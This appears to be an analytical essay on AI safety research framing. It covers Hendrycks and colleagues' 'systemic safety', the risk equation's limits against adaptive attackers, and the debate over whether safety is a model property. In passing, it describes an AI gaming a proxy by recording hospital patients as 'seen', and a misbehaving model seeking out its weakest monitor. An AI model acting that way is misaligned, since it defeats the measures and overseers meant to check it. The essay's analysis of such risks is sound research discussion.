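In the September 2021 abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues called the fourth problem External Safety and described it as "reducing risks to how ML [machine learning] systems are handled". In the latest version, they call it Systemic Safety and describe it as "reducing systemic hazards". The new name was in use by June 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika published their follow-up.

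The research itself barely changed. Under the heading, both versions list the same two topics, machine learning for cybersecurity and better-informed decision making, and the same kinds of risk that each would reduce.

The rest of the abstract suggests a reason for the new name. Its description of alignment changed from "steering ML systems" to "reducing inherent model hazards", so alignment now covered hazards in the model and the fourth problem covered hazards from the system around it. This division is tidier and closer to the vocabulary of accident research. "External" was also a slightly awkward word for a company's managers and safety staff, who are outside the model but inside the organisation that has the accident.

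The new wording is also broader. A risk to how people handle an AI system can exist only where someone has one, but a hospital with old software and no backups can count as a systemic hazard even if it has never used AI.

### Insecure software

A model runs on ordinary computers and receives instructions through ordinary software, so an attacker can control what it does without fooling it. Suppose a delivery company has driverless vans that nobody has managed to trick with a doctored stop sign. If the vans accept new routes from anyone with the maintenance password, and an employee has reused that password on another site, a thief could send the whole fleet to his own warehouse even though the model passes every robustness test.

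Theft of the model is worse, because the thief can undo the safety work. A developer may have trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use it. But the weights are files, and someone who copies them can run the model unmonitored, train it further until it stops refusing, and pass it on. Hendrycks and Mazeika contrast model weights with earlier weapons, which were much harder to duplicate. If a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to release, most of the developer's other precautions depend on nobody stealing it.

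Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about attacks that use AI as the weapon. Hacking took specialised skill in 2021, and they thought people might fine-tune a model for it (train it further on that task), which would let far less skilled attackers break into systems. They reasoned that defenders can rarely make a break-in impossible, but can make it expensive enough to deter most attackers. If a break-in takes $10,000 of a skilled person's time and a small clinic would pay a ransom of $2,000, attacking the clinic loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the clinic's computers are no weaker than before.

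The damage can also be physical. They cite an analysis of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet took a skilled and well-funded team and used no machine learning, so it is good evidence of what insecure software makes possible but not of how much AI would add.

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed training models to spot intruders, recognise disguised malicious programs and repair insecure code. They advised people to stick to clearly defensive techniques. This is difficult because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, and their own list included models that find flaws. The 2022 follow-up was stricter and ruled out automated penetration testers, which look for weaknesses by attacking a system.

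### Leaders in a crisis

Even a reliable AI system can be dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared such a system to nuclear weapons, which they called a dependable technology that misunderstanding and political turbulence made especially unsafe during the Cold War. The technology seems less dependable than that, given the miswired alarm in Wisconsin. Their paper mentioned several close calls without naming any. Hendrycks and Mazeika named the Cuban missile crisis, in a single sentence, as an example of leaders having to decide quickly and with little foresight while emotions were high. Better advice could have prevented only some of the dangers in that crisis.

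On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them two days later. Many of his advisers at first favoured bombing the sites, and his military chiefs came to favour an invasion as well. Kennedy kept the discovery secret and let his advisers argue for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade instead, which gave Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to respond before anyone fired a shot. Kennedy later said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently.

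His advisers did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, learned this about thirty years later.

By 27 October neither leader was fully in control of his own forces. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's group had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing the missile battery responsible, but he decided to wait. Another American plane, on a flight to the Arctic, strayed into Soviet airspace. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the submarine's captain thought war had begun and wanted to use the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked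 him out of it.

That evening Kennedy's brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed two kinds of tool for leaders in such a position. One would assign probabilities to future events, so that people could later check its accuracy. The other would raise questions that nobody in the room had asked and bring up similar cases from history. The second might well have helped in the first week. It should raise questions like "What if the troops already have nuclear weapons?", and an invasion looks much less attractive to anyone who takes that question seriously. A forecast would probably have helped less, because the facts it needed were secret.

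Neither tool would have done much to reduce the danger from the submarine or from the officers who shot down the plane. Those dangers arose because people far from Moscow had the means to start a war and poor communications with their superiors. Kennedy credited his good judgement to having had time. This is a slight problem for the proposal, since a fast and confident adviser could tempt a leader to decide on the first day. Hendrycks and his co-authors saw part of this problem and warned against relying too much on forecasts and against presenting them in a way that encourages risk-taking.

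The follow-up also called the whole area tentative because work on forecasting might make AI more capable in general, which could increase other risks. There is a similar worry about military use. Predicting a rival's behaviour helps a government both to avoid a war and to win one, and the government may be more interested in winning.

It would also be hard to know whether the tools worked. The 2021 paper suggested testing them on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. This should prevent a model from scoring well just because its training data included how the Cuban missile crisis ended. But there have been very few crises like that one, and a model that predicts elections and exports well could still be useless in the next crisis.

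The crisis is evidence that institutions affect how dangerous a technology is. It is weaker evidence that institutions matter as much as the technology itself, because the same quarrel between countries without nuclear weapons could not have killed hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon.

### Competition and conflict

Rivalry can push companies and states to use a technology before it is safe. The 2021 paper contributes least to this part of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss competition in their introduction, using the Boeing 737 MAX as the example. Under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on an old design instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without the pilots. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the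 cost of simulator training, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In their discussion of alignment, Hendrycks and his co-authors add that some companies have had incentives to cut corners on safety, but they don't turn either point into a research problem. Their section on the environment has one sentence on cooperation, which they thought might emerge as a research area. It mentions conflict mostly as the setting where leaders have to make decisions, or as something that cyberattacks might provoke.

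Hendrycks and Mazeika made cooperation a full problem in 2022, with the name Cooperative AI, and graded it along with the other two. The grades are out of three:

| Problem | Year | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2021 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision making | 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 2022 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

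Cooperation was the first problem about the systems around models to get the top grade for importance, but it also got the bottom grade for tractability. A researcher going by these grades has no obvious reason to prefer it to cyber defence.

The follow-up also connects cyberattacks to war more explicitly. Large automated attacks could bring great powers into conflict, and states in conflict have more reason to look for devastating new weapons, including AI weapons. If so, better network security would reduce catastrophic risk even on networks that run no AI. Each step is plausible, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not estimate how likely any of them is, and the combined probability falls quickly with each step. If an attack had an even chance of causing a conflict, the conflict an even chance of producing such a weapon, and the weapon an even chance of being used, only one attack in eight would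 lead to the weapon's use.

It's less clear that the proposed research suits the problem. Cooperative AI, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it, is mostly about AI systems that get on well with people and with one another. Such systems might help strangers, return favours and track reputations. This could matter a lot if AI agents come to negotiate for companies and governments. But cooperative AI would have done little for Boeing, which was under pressure from a rival with a more efficient plane. Companies under that kind of pressure probably need a regulator that holds all of them to the same standard. The 2021 paper calls policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, but leaves it to others.

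### Protecting the model, or protecting people from it

The 2021 paper started from the need to protect models from dangers in the world around them. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that machine learning systems are more likely to "fail or be misdirected" when their surroundings are "insecure or turbulent". Hendrycks's later textbook presents systemic safety in nearly the opposite way, as a means of protecting society from AI.

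By 2022 the emphasis had moved to people using AI to attack others. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as reducing "system-level risks, such as malicious applications of AI and poor epistemics". ("Epistemics" here means how well people form their beliefs.) The work on decision making changed in the same way. Its rationale in 2021 was that leaders needed help because they might be in charge of powerful AI systems, and by 2022 it was also meant to protect them from "highly persuasive AI". The textbook then put the protection of society first.

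This was a shift in emphasis more than a change of mind. The 2021 paper already discussed attacks on power grids and proposed research to limit the harm that automated cyberattacks do "to ML and other systems". The phrase "and other systems" already included the later view, though this was not apparent from the abstract.

Interpretations of the idea still differed in 2024. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* treats systemic safety as running AI systems in secure environments and building them from trustworthy software, which mainly protects the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes it as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy a system, which could mean either protecting the model or reducing hazards in the systems around it.

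The direction matters because it determines who should get help first. To stop thieves taking the most dangerous models, defenders have to secure the few companies that hold them, which can generally afford it. Protecting society means securing thousands of hospitals, water companies and town councils, many of which struggle to pay for any IT staff. Better security for model weights does not directly help a hospital whose attackers already have a capable model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding them against theft no longer helps, so the remaining option is to work on society's defences.

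Keeping intruders away from a model is most useful if the model behaves well when left alone. If its goals are dangerous, containing it is the harder job. Defenses against intruders may not do that, because the model is already inside the system and may have passwords that its operators gave it.

The two aims have different measures of success. Work to protect AI systems from their surroundings succeeds when those systems fail or misbehave less often, while work to protect society can succeed even if they fail just as often, provided each failure does less damage.

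### Are machine learning researchers the right people?

The 2021 paper argues only very briefly for giving this work to machine learning researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that technical fixes have limits, but suggest that researchers consider using their skills on hazards in the environment anyway. Choosing projects to suit the paper's readers is sensible, but it doesn't show that they would do the work well, let alone better than the people who already do it.

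The high grades for cyber defence give the case some support, but the paper defined neglectedness narrowly. A problem got three dots if leading machine learning conferences consistently published few papers on it. Computer security has its own conferences and a large industry, so a subject could be rare at machine learning conferences because security researchers were already covering it elsewhere. The paper itself cites a 1997 study that used machine learning to detect unusual behaviour on computers.

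The list also includes a 2010 paper in which Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, despite years of research, hardly anybody used machine learning to detect intruders in practice. One reason they gave was the harm that mistakes do. Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one harmless event in a thousand. That is excellent by the usual standards of machine learning, but the security staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the nine real ones, and would soon stop checking them. A machine learning researcher new to security could easily spend a year making the detector catch the tenth attack, which would not help staff who had stopped checking the alarms.

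Repairing insecure code is a better match for these researchers' skills. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected models that write code to become able to fix its security flaws as well, and machine learning researchers train such models. But general progress in coding might produce that ability without any help from safety researchers. There would then be a shortage of people to install the fixes, and a more capable model doesn't make anyone install them. Attackers often get in through a flaw for which a fix has been available for months, or with a password that an employee gave away.

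Much the same is true of advice to leaders. Machine learning researchers can build a forecasting system and measure its accuracy, but whether a president pays attention to it during a crisis depends on his staff, his habits and whom he trusts. Former officials are likely to know more about that than the researchers do.

The premise seems most plausible where only a model is missing and someone in the hospital or the ministry has already agreed to use it. In their questionnaire for safety projects, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether the approach depends strongly on human reliability. They regard a yes as a weakness, because they hold that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. It would be hard to answer no for a tool meant to warn a tired security team or advise a frightened president.

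## 2022 to 2024: what the risk equation shows about dividing safety work, and what it does not

The risk equation came into machine learning research largely through Hendrycks, who included an early version with colleagues in a footnote to their 2021 paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika set it out more fully in 2022, and Hendrycks also used it in his online ML Safety Course and in the 2024 textbook. It appeals to anyone who has to divide up safety work, because each of its terms is something people could try to reduce. It helps with comparing safety measures, but only under assumptions that often fail for AI. It can't show what share of the risk comes from models and what share from their surroundings, because it multiplies its terms together, and a product can't be split into a share for each factor.

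### The formula and its variants

The textbook begins with two factors. The risk from a hazard is the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. The textbook then splits the risk further and adds up the results for every hazardous event that could happen:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The symbol Σ means "work out this product for each hazardous event h, then add the products". For a car journey, one product might cover skidding on ice and another brake failure.

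Here, P(h) is the probability of an accident for somebody already in contact with the hazard. In the care home, the number of people who walk on the wet floor is part of exposure, so including it in P(h) would count it twice.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's shorter version covers a single hazard, and its "hazard" term combines how common the danger is with how severe.

Hendrycks and Mazeika, like the textbook, sometimes divide by ability to cope, but this works poorly for the disasters that worry these researchers most. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lose control of a very capable AI, their ability to cope may be zero. Division by zero is undefined, but they take the risk to be limitless. The textbook calls such a case a *risk of ruin*, meaning permanent destruction of the whole system, and describes the risk as astronomically large or infinite. An infinite risk can't guide choices.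 Half of infinity is still infinity, so a measure that halved the chance of human extinction would seem to achieve nothing.

Multiplying by the share of the harm that remains after recovery would be simpler than dividing. That share is 0.25 for a town that eventually recovers three quarters of its losses and 1 for an extinct species, so the result stays finite as long as the harm is finite.

For ruin itself, Hendrycks and Mazeika have a better tool in the same paper, which they call nines of reliability. If p is the chance of avoiding failure, the number of nines is

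k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Suppose civilisation has a constant 1% chance of ending each year. It will last about 100 years on average. Adding a nine cuts the chance to 0.1% and raises the average to about 1,000 years, and the next nine raises it to 10,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that this kind of work doesn't suffer steeply diminishing returns. That is true of the benefits, but the textbook notes that each improvement generally gets harder to achieve as reliability approaches 100%, so the returns per year of work could still fall quickly.

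### Which research goes with which term

All four of these sources match areas of AI research to terms in the equation, and they mostly agree:

| | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | What systemic safety does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness | Reduces systemic hazards |
| 2022 follow-up | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness | Reduces all three terms |
| ML Safety Course | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness | Reduces risks in general |
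| 2024 textbook | Control | Monitoring | Robustness | Reduces hazards in the AI's environment |

"Control" in the textbook means making AI systems controllable and less dangerous in themselves, for example by weakening any tendency to seek power.

The textbook illustrates the matching with proxy gaming, in which an AI does well on a measurable stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal. Say a hospital uses an AI to shorten waiting times, and the AI starts recording patients as "seen" when a receptionist has only said hello. The hospital can reduce its exposure by watching for odd patterns in the records, so that staff catch the problem in its first week. It can reduce the hazard by using an AI that aims at what the hospital wants, and by limiting what the AI can do. It can reduce its vulnerability by choosing a better measure than the time until "seen", making the AI harder to fool, or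 depending less on AI.

Most of this is sensible, but "vulnerability" is applied to two different things. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the equation with a chemical plant, whose owners can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from any town, and give the workers protective clothing. The plant is the source of the danger, and the workers and townspeople are at risk. When Hendrycks and Mazeika turn to AI, the vulnerable party is mainly the model itself, as it was in the 2021 footnote. Treating a more robust model as a reduction in vulnerability is a bit like counting the plant's fire doors as protective clothing. The closest equivalent to the workers' clothing is probably something like a hospital's backups, which robustness research doesn't cover.

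The exposure term also refers to a different party. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that anomaly detection, a kind of monitoring, reduces the *operator's* exposure to hazards. The hazard term therefore describes the danger the model poses, the exposure term describes the people who run it, and the vulnerability term describes the model as the thing harmed, so multiplying the three would not give the risk to anybody in particular.

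Hendrycks and his co-authors do consider society. Hendrycks and Mazeika state that systemic safety reduces vulnerability, exposure and hazard, which covers backups and much else, and "depend less on AI" is plainly advice about society. But a student who treats the three terms as a to-do list could easily conclude that the list is complete, because each term has a branch of model research beside it. The textbook makes this mistake slightly more likely, since it presents control, monitoring and robustness as the three areas that the equation suggests and only afterwards introduces the environment as another approach.

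### Society as the thing at risk

The remedy is to decide who is at risk and define every term for them. Take utilities, the companies that supply water and electricity, and the danger that criminals will use AI to attack their computers:

- Hazard is the number of attacks and the damage an attack does when it succeeds.
- Exposure is the share of utilities that the attackers can reach.
- Vulnerability is the share of attacks that succeed against the utilities they reach.
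- Ability to cope is how much of the damage a utility can avoid or undo by recovering quickly.

With these definitions, nearly all work on models falls under hazard. Training a model to refuse criminal requests lowers the number of attacks, and so does robustness research that makes the model harder to trick into helping. Better security on the developer's computers also reduces hazard, since thieves who can't copy the model can't attack anyone with it. That security is part of the model's surroundings, so dividing work between models and their surroundings is not the same as dividing it between hazard and the other terms.

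The definitions also show that testing a model can settle only part of a risk estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring what models can do. It treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk, which makes a capability score one input to a risk estimate. It calls for estimates of likelihood and harm, built on a scenario that runs from the hazard to the damage. A hacking score helps to estimate the number of attacks, but the loss also depends on facts about the utilities that no test of the model could reveal.

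Some researchers have started to collect information about exposure and sensitivity. In MIT's expert survey, an organisation's exposure is how much its people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems, and its sensitivity is how much harm it would suffer if the hazard occurred. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post on the same survey, reports that across most risks the experts considered information, finance and insurance, and national security the most vulnerable sectors. These are expert judgements rather than measurements. The definition of exposure also fits some dangers better than others. Under it, a small water company that uses no AI would seem to have very little exposure, yet a criminal with a capable model could still shut the company down.

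### An invented example

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that criminals using AI launch 100 attacks a year, spread evenly over a country's 1,000 utilities. They can reach 40% of the utilities over the internet. Half of those have not installed the latest security fixes, and an attack succeeds only against a utility that is both reachable and unpatched. Each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is

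100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $10 million = $200 million a year.

AI developers might halve the number of attacks by making their models refuse more reliably. The utilities might take control systems off the internet at half of the reachable companies, install the fixes at half of the unpatched companies, or keep backups that halve the cost of each successful attack. Any one of these measures would bring the loss down to $100 million.

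The original $200 million can't be divided into a share due to the attackers' AI and a share due to the utilities. There would have been no loss without the attacks, but there would also have been none if every utility had been unreachable, or if every utility had been patched. By that reasoning, each of the three factors accounts for 100% of the loss, and the total is 300%. Asking for each factor's share is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. So the claim that surroundings matter "as much as" models can't mean that they cause half of the risk.

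Shares of the improvement do make sense for a change between two particular situations. If the number of attacks falls by half and the number of reachable utilities falls by three quarters, the loss falls to an eighth, from $200 million to $25 million. Since log 8 = log 2 + log 4, the fall in attacks contributes a third of the improvement on a logarithmic scale and the fall in exposure contributes two thirds. These shares apply only to that pair of changes, and a sufficiently ambitious programme for the models would reverse them.

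### Comparing measures

Although a product can't be divided into shares belonging to each factor, it does provide a rule for choosing between measures. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry from the effective altruism community, describes three layers of protection against a catastrophe: preventing it, responding before it spreads, and being resilient enough to survive it. If the total risk is the product of the risks these layers guard against, halving any one of those risks halves the total, however large or small that one was.

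Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of starting, a 1% chance of spreading worldwide if it starts, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it spreads. The overall chance that it kills everyone is 1 in 2,000. Improving the chance of survival from 50% to 75% would halve that risk to 1 in 4,000, and so would cutting the chance of spread from 1% to 0.5%, although the first looks like a much bigger achievement.

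The choice therefore depends on the cost of a given percentage cut. If it would cost $20 million a year to halve the attacks on utilities and $10 million to halve the number of unpatched utilities, the country should start with the patches. But the second halving might cost more than the first. The first might involve large companies with IT departments, while the second involves 100 rural water boards with one part-time technician each and costs $40 million. The country should then switch to work on models, which would halve the attacks for $20 million.

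Progress on models also reduces the value of protecting utilities, and vice versa. Halving the attacks saves $100 million if nobody has done anything else, but only $50 million if the utilities have already halved their weaknesses.

The textbook concludes from the equation that it is crucial to pursue control, monitoring and robustness together rather than rely on one of them. That is probably good advice, but it doesn't follow from the multiplication. If any term falls to zero, the risk from that hazard falls to zero, so perfecting one kind of protection would make the others unnecessary. The better reason to combine them is that nobody knows how to perfect any of them, and the easy improvements in each tend to run out.

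The example so far has covered one hazardous event, but the textbook's formula adds up many. Suppose the utilities also lose $100 million a year to criminals who don't use AI, and $60 million to faulty software updates. Backups that halve every loss would save $180 million, while halving the AI attacks would save $100 million. If both cost the same, a government should clearly prefer the backups. A charity that funds only AI safety might not, because $80 million of the savings have nothing to do with AI.

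Work on models can also have broad effects. A model that reliably refuses to help with crime protects hospitals and banks as well as utilities, in every country where people use it, without anyone having to visit 1,000 companies. So the sum favours broad measures, whether in society or in models.

### Attackers who choose their targets

All of this assumed that attacks hit utilities at random, as an earthquake might. Real attackers can easily scan the internet for computers that respond. If they aim all 100 attacks at utilities they can reach, half succeed and the loss rises to $500 million, even though the model and the utilities have not changed.

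If half of the reachable utilities are taken off the internet, the attackers still have 200 to choose from. They still make 100 attacks, half still succeed, and the loss is still $500 million. An official who relied on the equation would have wrongly promised to halve the loss.

Attackers who could also see which utilities had missed their security fixes would do even better. Here is the loss in millions of dollars a year for each measure and each kind of attacker, assuming that each utility suffers at most one attack a year:

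| Measure | Random targets | Only reachable targets | Only reachable and unpatched targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Halve the attacks | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Halve the reachable utilities | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Halve the unpatched utilities | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Halve the cost of each success | 100 | 250 | 500 |

Measures that fully protect some utilities and do nothing for others lose their value once attackers can tell them apart. Backups keep their value here because every utility has them. If only half had perfect backups, attackers would target the other half.

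Reducing exposure can still help, but the benefit may come late. When the attackers choose only among reachable utilities, the loss stays at $500 million until fewer than 100 are left. After that, it falls by $5 million for each utility taken off the internet. A country could take 300 of its 400 reachable utilities off the internet, see no improvement, and abandon the programme just before it started to work. In practice the benefit would probably arrive more gradually, because some attackers would give up as targets got harder to find. Others would switch to hospitals, which would protect the utilities without reducing the harm to the country.

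The table also overstates the benefit of work on models, because criminals can choose their models as well as their targets. If one developer's model refuses to help and a rival's equally good model agrees, the number of attacks hardly changes. To halve the attacks, nearly all of the capable models would have to refuse, or at least enough of them that the remaining ones are noticeably worse at hacking.

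Analysts of terrorism had reached similar conclusions years before. The US Department of Homeland Security used a formula much like the risk equation, whose factors were threat, vulnerability and consequence. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) gave a case in which this kind of reasoning leads to the wrong defence. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

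If the attacker has to decide on these odds, he picks B. Preparing heavily for B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 for preparing lightly for both. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and he goes ahead with it. Otherwise he switches to A, which has its usual 30% chance. The expected deaths are now:

- heavy preparation for B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000
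- light preparation for both: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000

A different defence is now better, although both plans have the same odds of success as before. An AI that could easily test plans for an attacker might cause this change, and the defender would not see it in their estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can check both plans, because he will sometimes find that neither would work and give up. The chance of an attack does fall, to 72%, but every one of those attacks succeeds. An attacker who can't check anything succeeds only 60% of the time, so before any defences, the defender is worse off against the better-informed attacker.

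They also describe how a risk estimate can change the risk it measures. Suppose the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects defences there, avoids the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might choose the attack ranked first, which would make the ranking right even if the defender drew it up at random. This problem doesn't arise with earthquakes, which are unaffected by hazard maps, but it does for a government that publishes a list of its worst-protected hospitals.

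Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, recommends that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each defence they could afford, then choose the defence that does best given that response. For the utilities, this means comparing measures within whichever column fits the attackers. If the defenders don't know which column that is, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the measure with the least bad worst case. Halving the attacks and halving the cost of each successful attack tie for best, each with a worst case of $500 million, compared with $1 billion for the other measures.

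An AI system might itself choose which weakness to exploit. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) started from methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where analysts can often combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They argue that this is not enough for modern AI, partly because the models don't divide neatly into parts and partly because an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had listed. If a misbehaving model looks for its weakest monitor, strengthening half of the monitors may achieve as little as taking half of the utilities offline.

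### Factors that rise together

Multiplying the factors' averages gives the right average for their product only if the factors vary independently, and Cox lists correlation between factors as one of the formula's failings. Touzet and colleagues similarly think that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

Return to attackers who choose at random, and suppose that in half of all years somebody announces a serious flaw in the software that utilities use. In those years criminals launch 150 attacks and 80% of utilities are unpatched. In quiet years there are 50 attacks and only 20% are unpatched. The averages are still 100 attacks and 50% unpatched, so the equation still gives $200 million. The real losses are $480 million in bad years and $40 million in quiet ones, for an average of $260 million. The general rule, for attacks A and the unpatched share U,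 is

average of (A × U) = (average A) × (average U) + covariance of A and U

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together. Here it is 15, which means that 65 of the 100 attacks a year meet an unpatched company, instead of 50.

A gap of this size can change priorities. If hospitals lose a steady $230 million a year, they would rank as the more urgent problem under the equation, although the utilities lose more. If companies instead hurry to install fixes whenever attacks increase, the covariance would be negative and the equation would overstate their losses.

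Patient attackers produce this pattern on purpose. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when his chance of success is above some threshold. A defender who measured vulnerability on an ordinary day would underestimate it, since the attacker doesn't strike on those days.

An average loss can be correct and still misleading. Suppose all the utilities buy their software from one supplier, so that each year either all of them are patched or none are, with equal probability. The average loss is still $200 million a year, as in the original example, but the loss in any given year is either nothing or $400 million. In a bad year, 40 utilities fail instead of the usual 20. If they fail in the same week, they will compete for the same repair crews and spare parts, and the fortieth failure may cost far more than $10 million. For somebody worried about catastrophes, that week matters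 more than the yearly average, and the equation leaves it out.

### A guide or a calculation

Nobody knows these quantities for AI nearly as precisely as in the example. If each of the four original numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the loss could be anywhere from $12.5 million to $3.2 billion, a 256-fold range, although all four errors are unlikely to point the same way. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as powers of ten, which seems about right. This uncertainty makes it much harder to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It matters less for choosing between measures, because if the factors do multiply, halving one of them halves the loss, whatever its size.

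Hendrycks and Mazeika also appear to contradict themselves. They follow Leveson in rejecting accident models that trace a disaster back along a chain of events to one root cause. Because complex systems have feedback loops and several causes at once, they think it is a mistake to demand that every safety researcher show a direct link to a particular failure. A critic might ask why they then offer a formula with three factors and no feedback loops.

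They reply that the equation was never meant for calculation, calling it "notional" and saying that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The textbook similarly explains that the equation is meant to show that risk rises when any term rises and falls when any term falls. A product also puts its factors in no particular order, so it does not describe a chain of events.

This reading removes the contradiction, but it also undermines the rule about percentage cuts, which requires real multiplication. If the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact somehow, halving the number of attacks might cut the loss by 5% or by 90%, and the equation gives no reason to prefer the cheapest halving. Even the weaker claim that reducing a factor reduces the loss failed for the utilities, where halving exposure did not reduce the loss at all.

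The equation is still useful for noticing omissions. A government that has funded only tests of models could use it to see that nobody has counted the reachable utilities or checked their backups. To argue that the backups deserve more money than alignment research, the government would need estimates of how much each would reduce the loss and a reasonable idea of how attackers would respond.

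## 2024 and 2025: the dispute over whether safety is a property of the model

In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors listed four problems in machine learning safety, three concerning the model and one concerning the systems around it. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and for what. They were writing mainly about misuse, and they concluded that most defences against it belong outside the model.

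### An email that anyone could have written

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake website. Suppose an email tells an accountant that a project is due tonight and asks her to check the attached budget. A colleague could have sent the same message. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal never has to show it to the model that writes the text. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including ordinary marketing emails.

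The phishing case differs from a jailbreak, where an attacker words a request so that the model breaks its own rules. Developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but training the model to follow its rules better doesn't help in the phishing case, because the model already follows them.

But the email still has to reach the accountant and fool her, which gives defenders several more chances to stop it. A scanner can check the attachment before she opens it, her browser can block known malicious sites, and her employer can train her to be suspicious of urgent deadlines. Security companies have worked on such tools for decades because people write phishing emails too, and the tools work in much the same way whoever wrote the text.

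In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended the example to a whole attack, in which the criminal also uses AI to search social media for targets and to exploit accounts with stolen passwords. They argue that no single task is malicious in itself, and that only the attacker's program shows how the tasks fit together. The argument is less convincing for the stolen passwords, which look bad in any context. It also depends on how much of the attack one model carries out, because a model that runs all of it has roughly the information that the attacker's program would have contained, while a model that writes one email has almost none. The attacker can hide how the tasks fit together by splitting them between several accounts, though that takes more work.

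Some defences operate between the model and the inbox. An investigator at the AI company can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal much more than a single request, and then close the account. This doesn't work against somebody who runs a published model on their own computer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are, for example by confirming that they work for a research institution, because it is harder to fake an employer than to make up a story. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wary of taking this too far. A model that could read somebody's private files would be better at judging their intentions, but anyone who hijacked the model might get the files too.

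### When the model is the right place

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to the 2024 essay two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He accepted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not their slogan. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the place where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, in his view, and blanket statements that exclude either don't help.

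The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that aligning models and attacking them to find weaknesses are not useless, and they listed exceptions of their own. Part of the dispute is also about a word, since *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which research topics count as AI safety in the first place. The practical disagreement is over which requests a model should refuse, and a rough calculation helps to sort them. For a given kind of request, let

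- q be the share that comes from people who mean harm,
- H be the average harm that follows from such a request,
- s be the share of that harm that a refusal would prevent, and
- B be the benefit of answering an honest request.

Refusing every request of that kind is worthwhile if

q × s × H > (1 − q) × B

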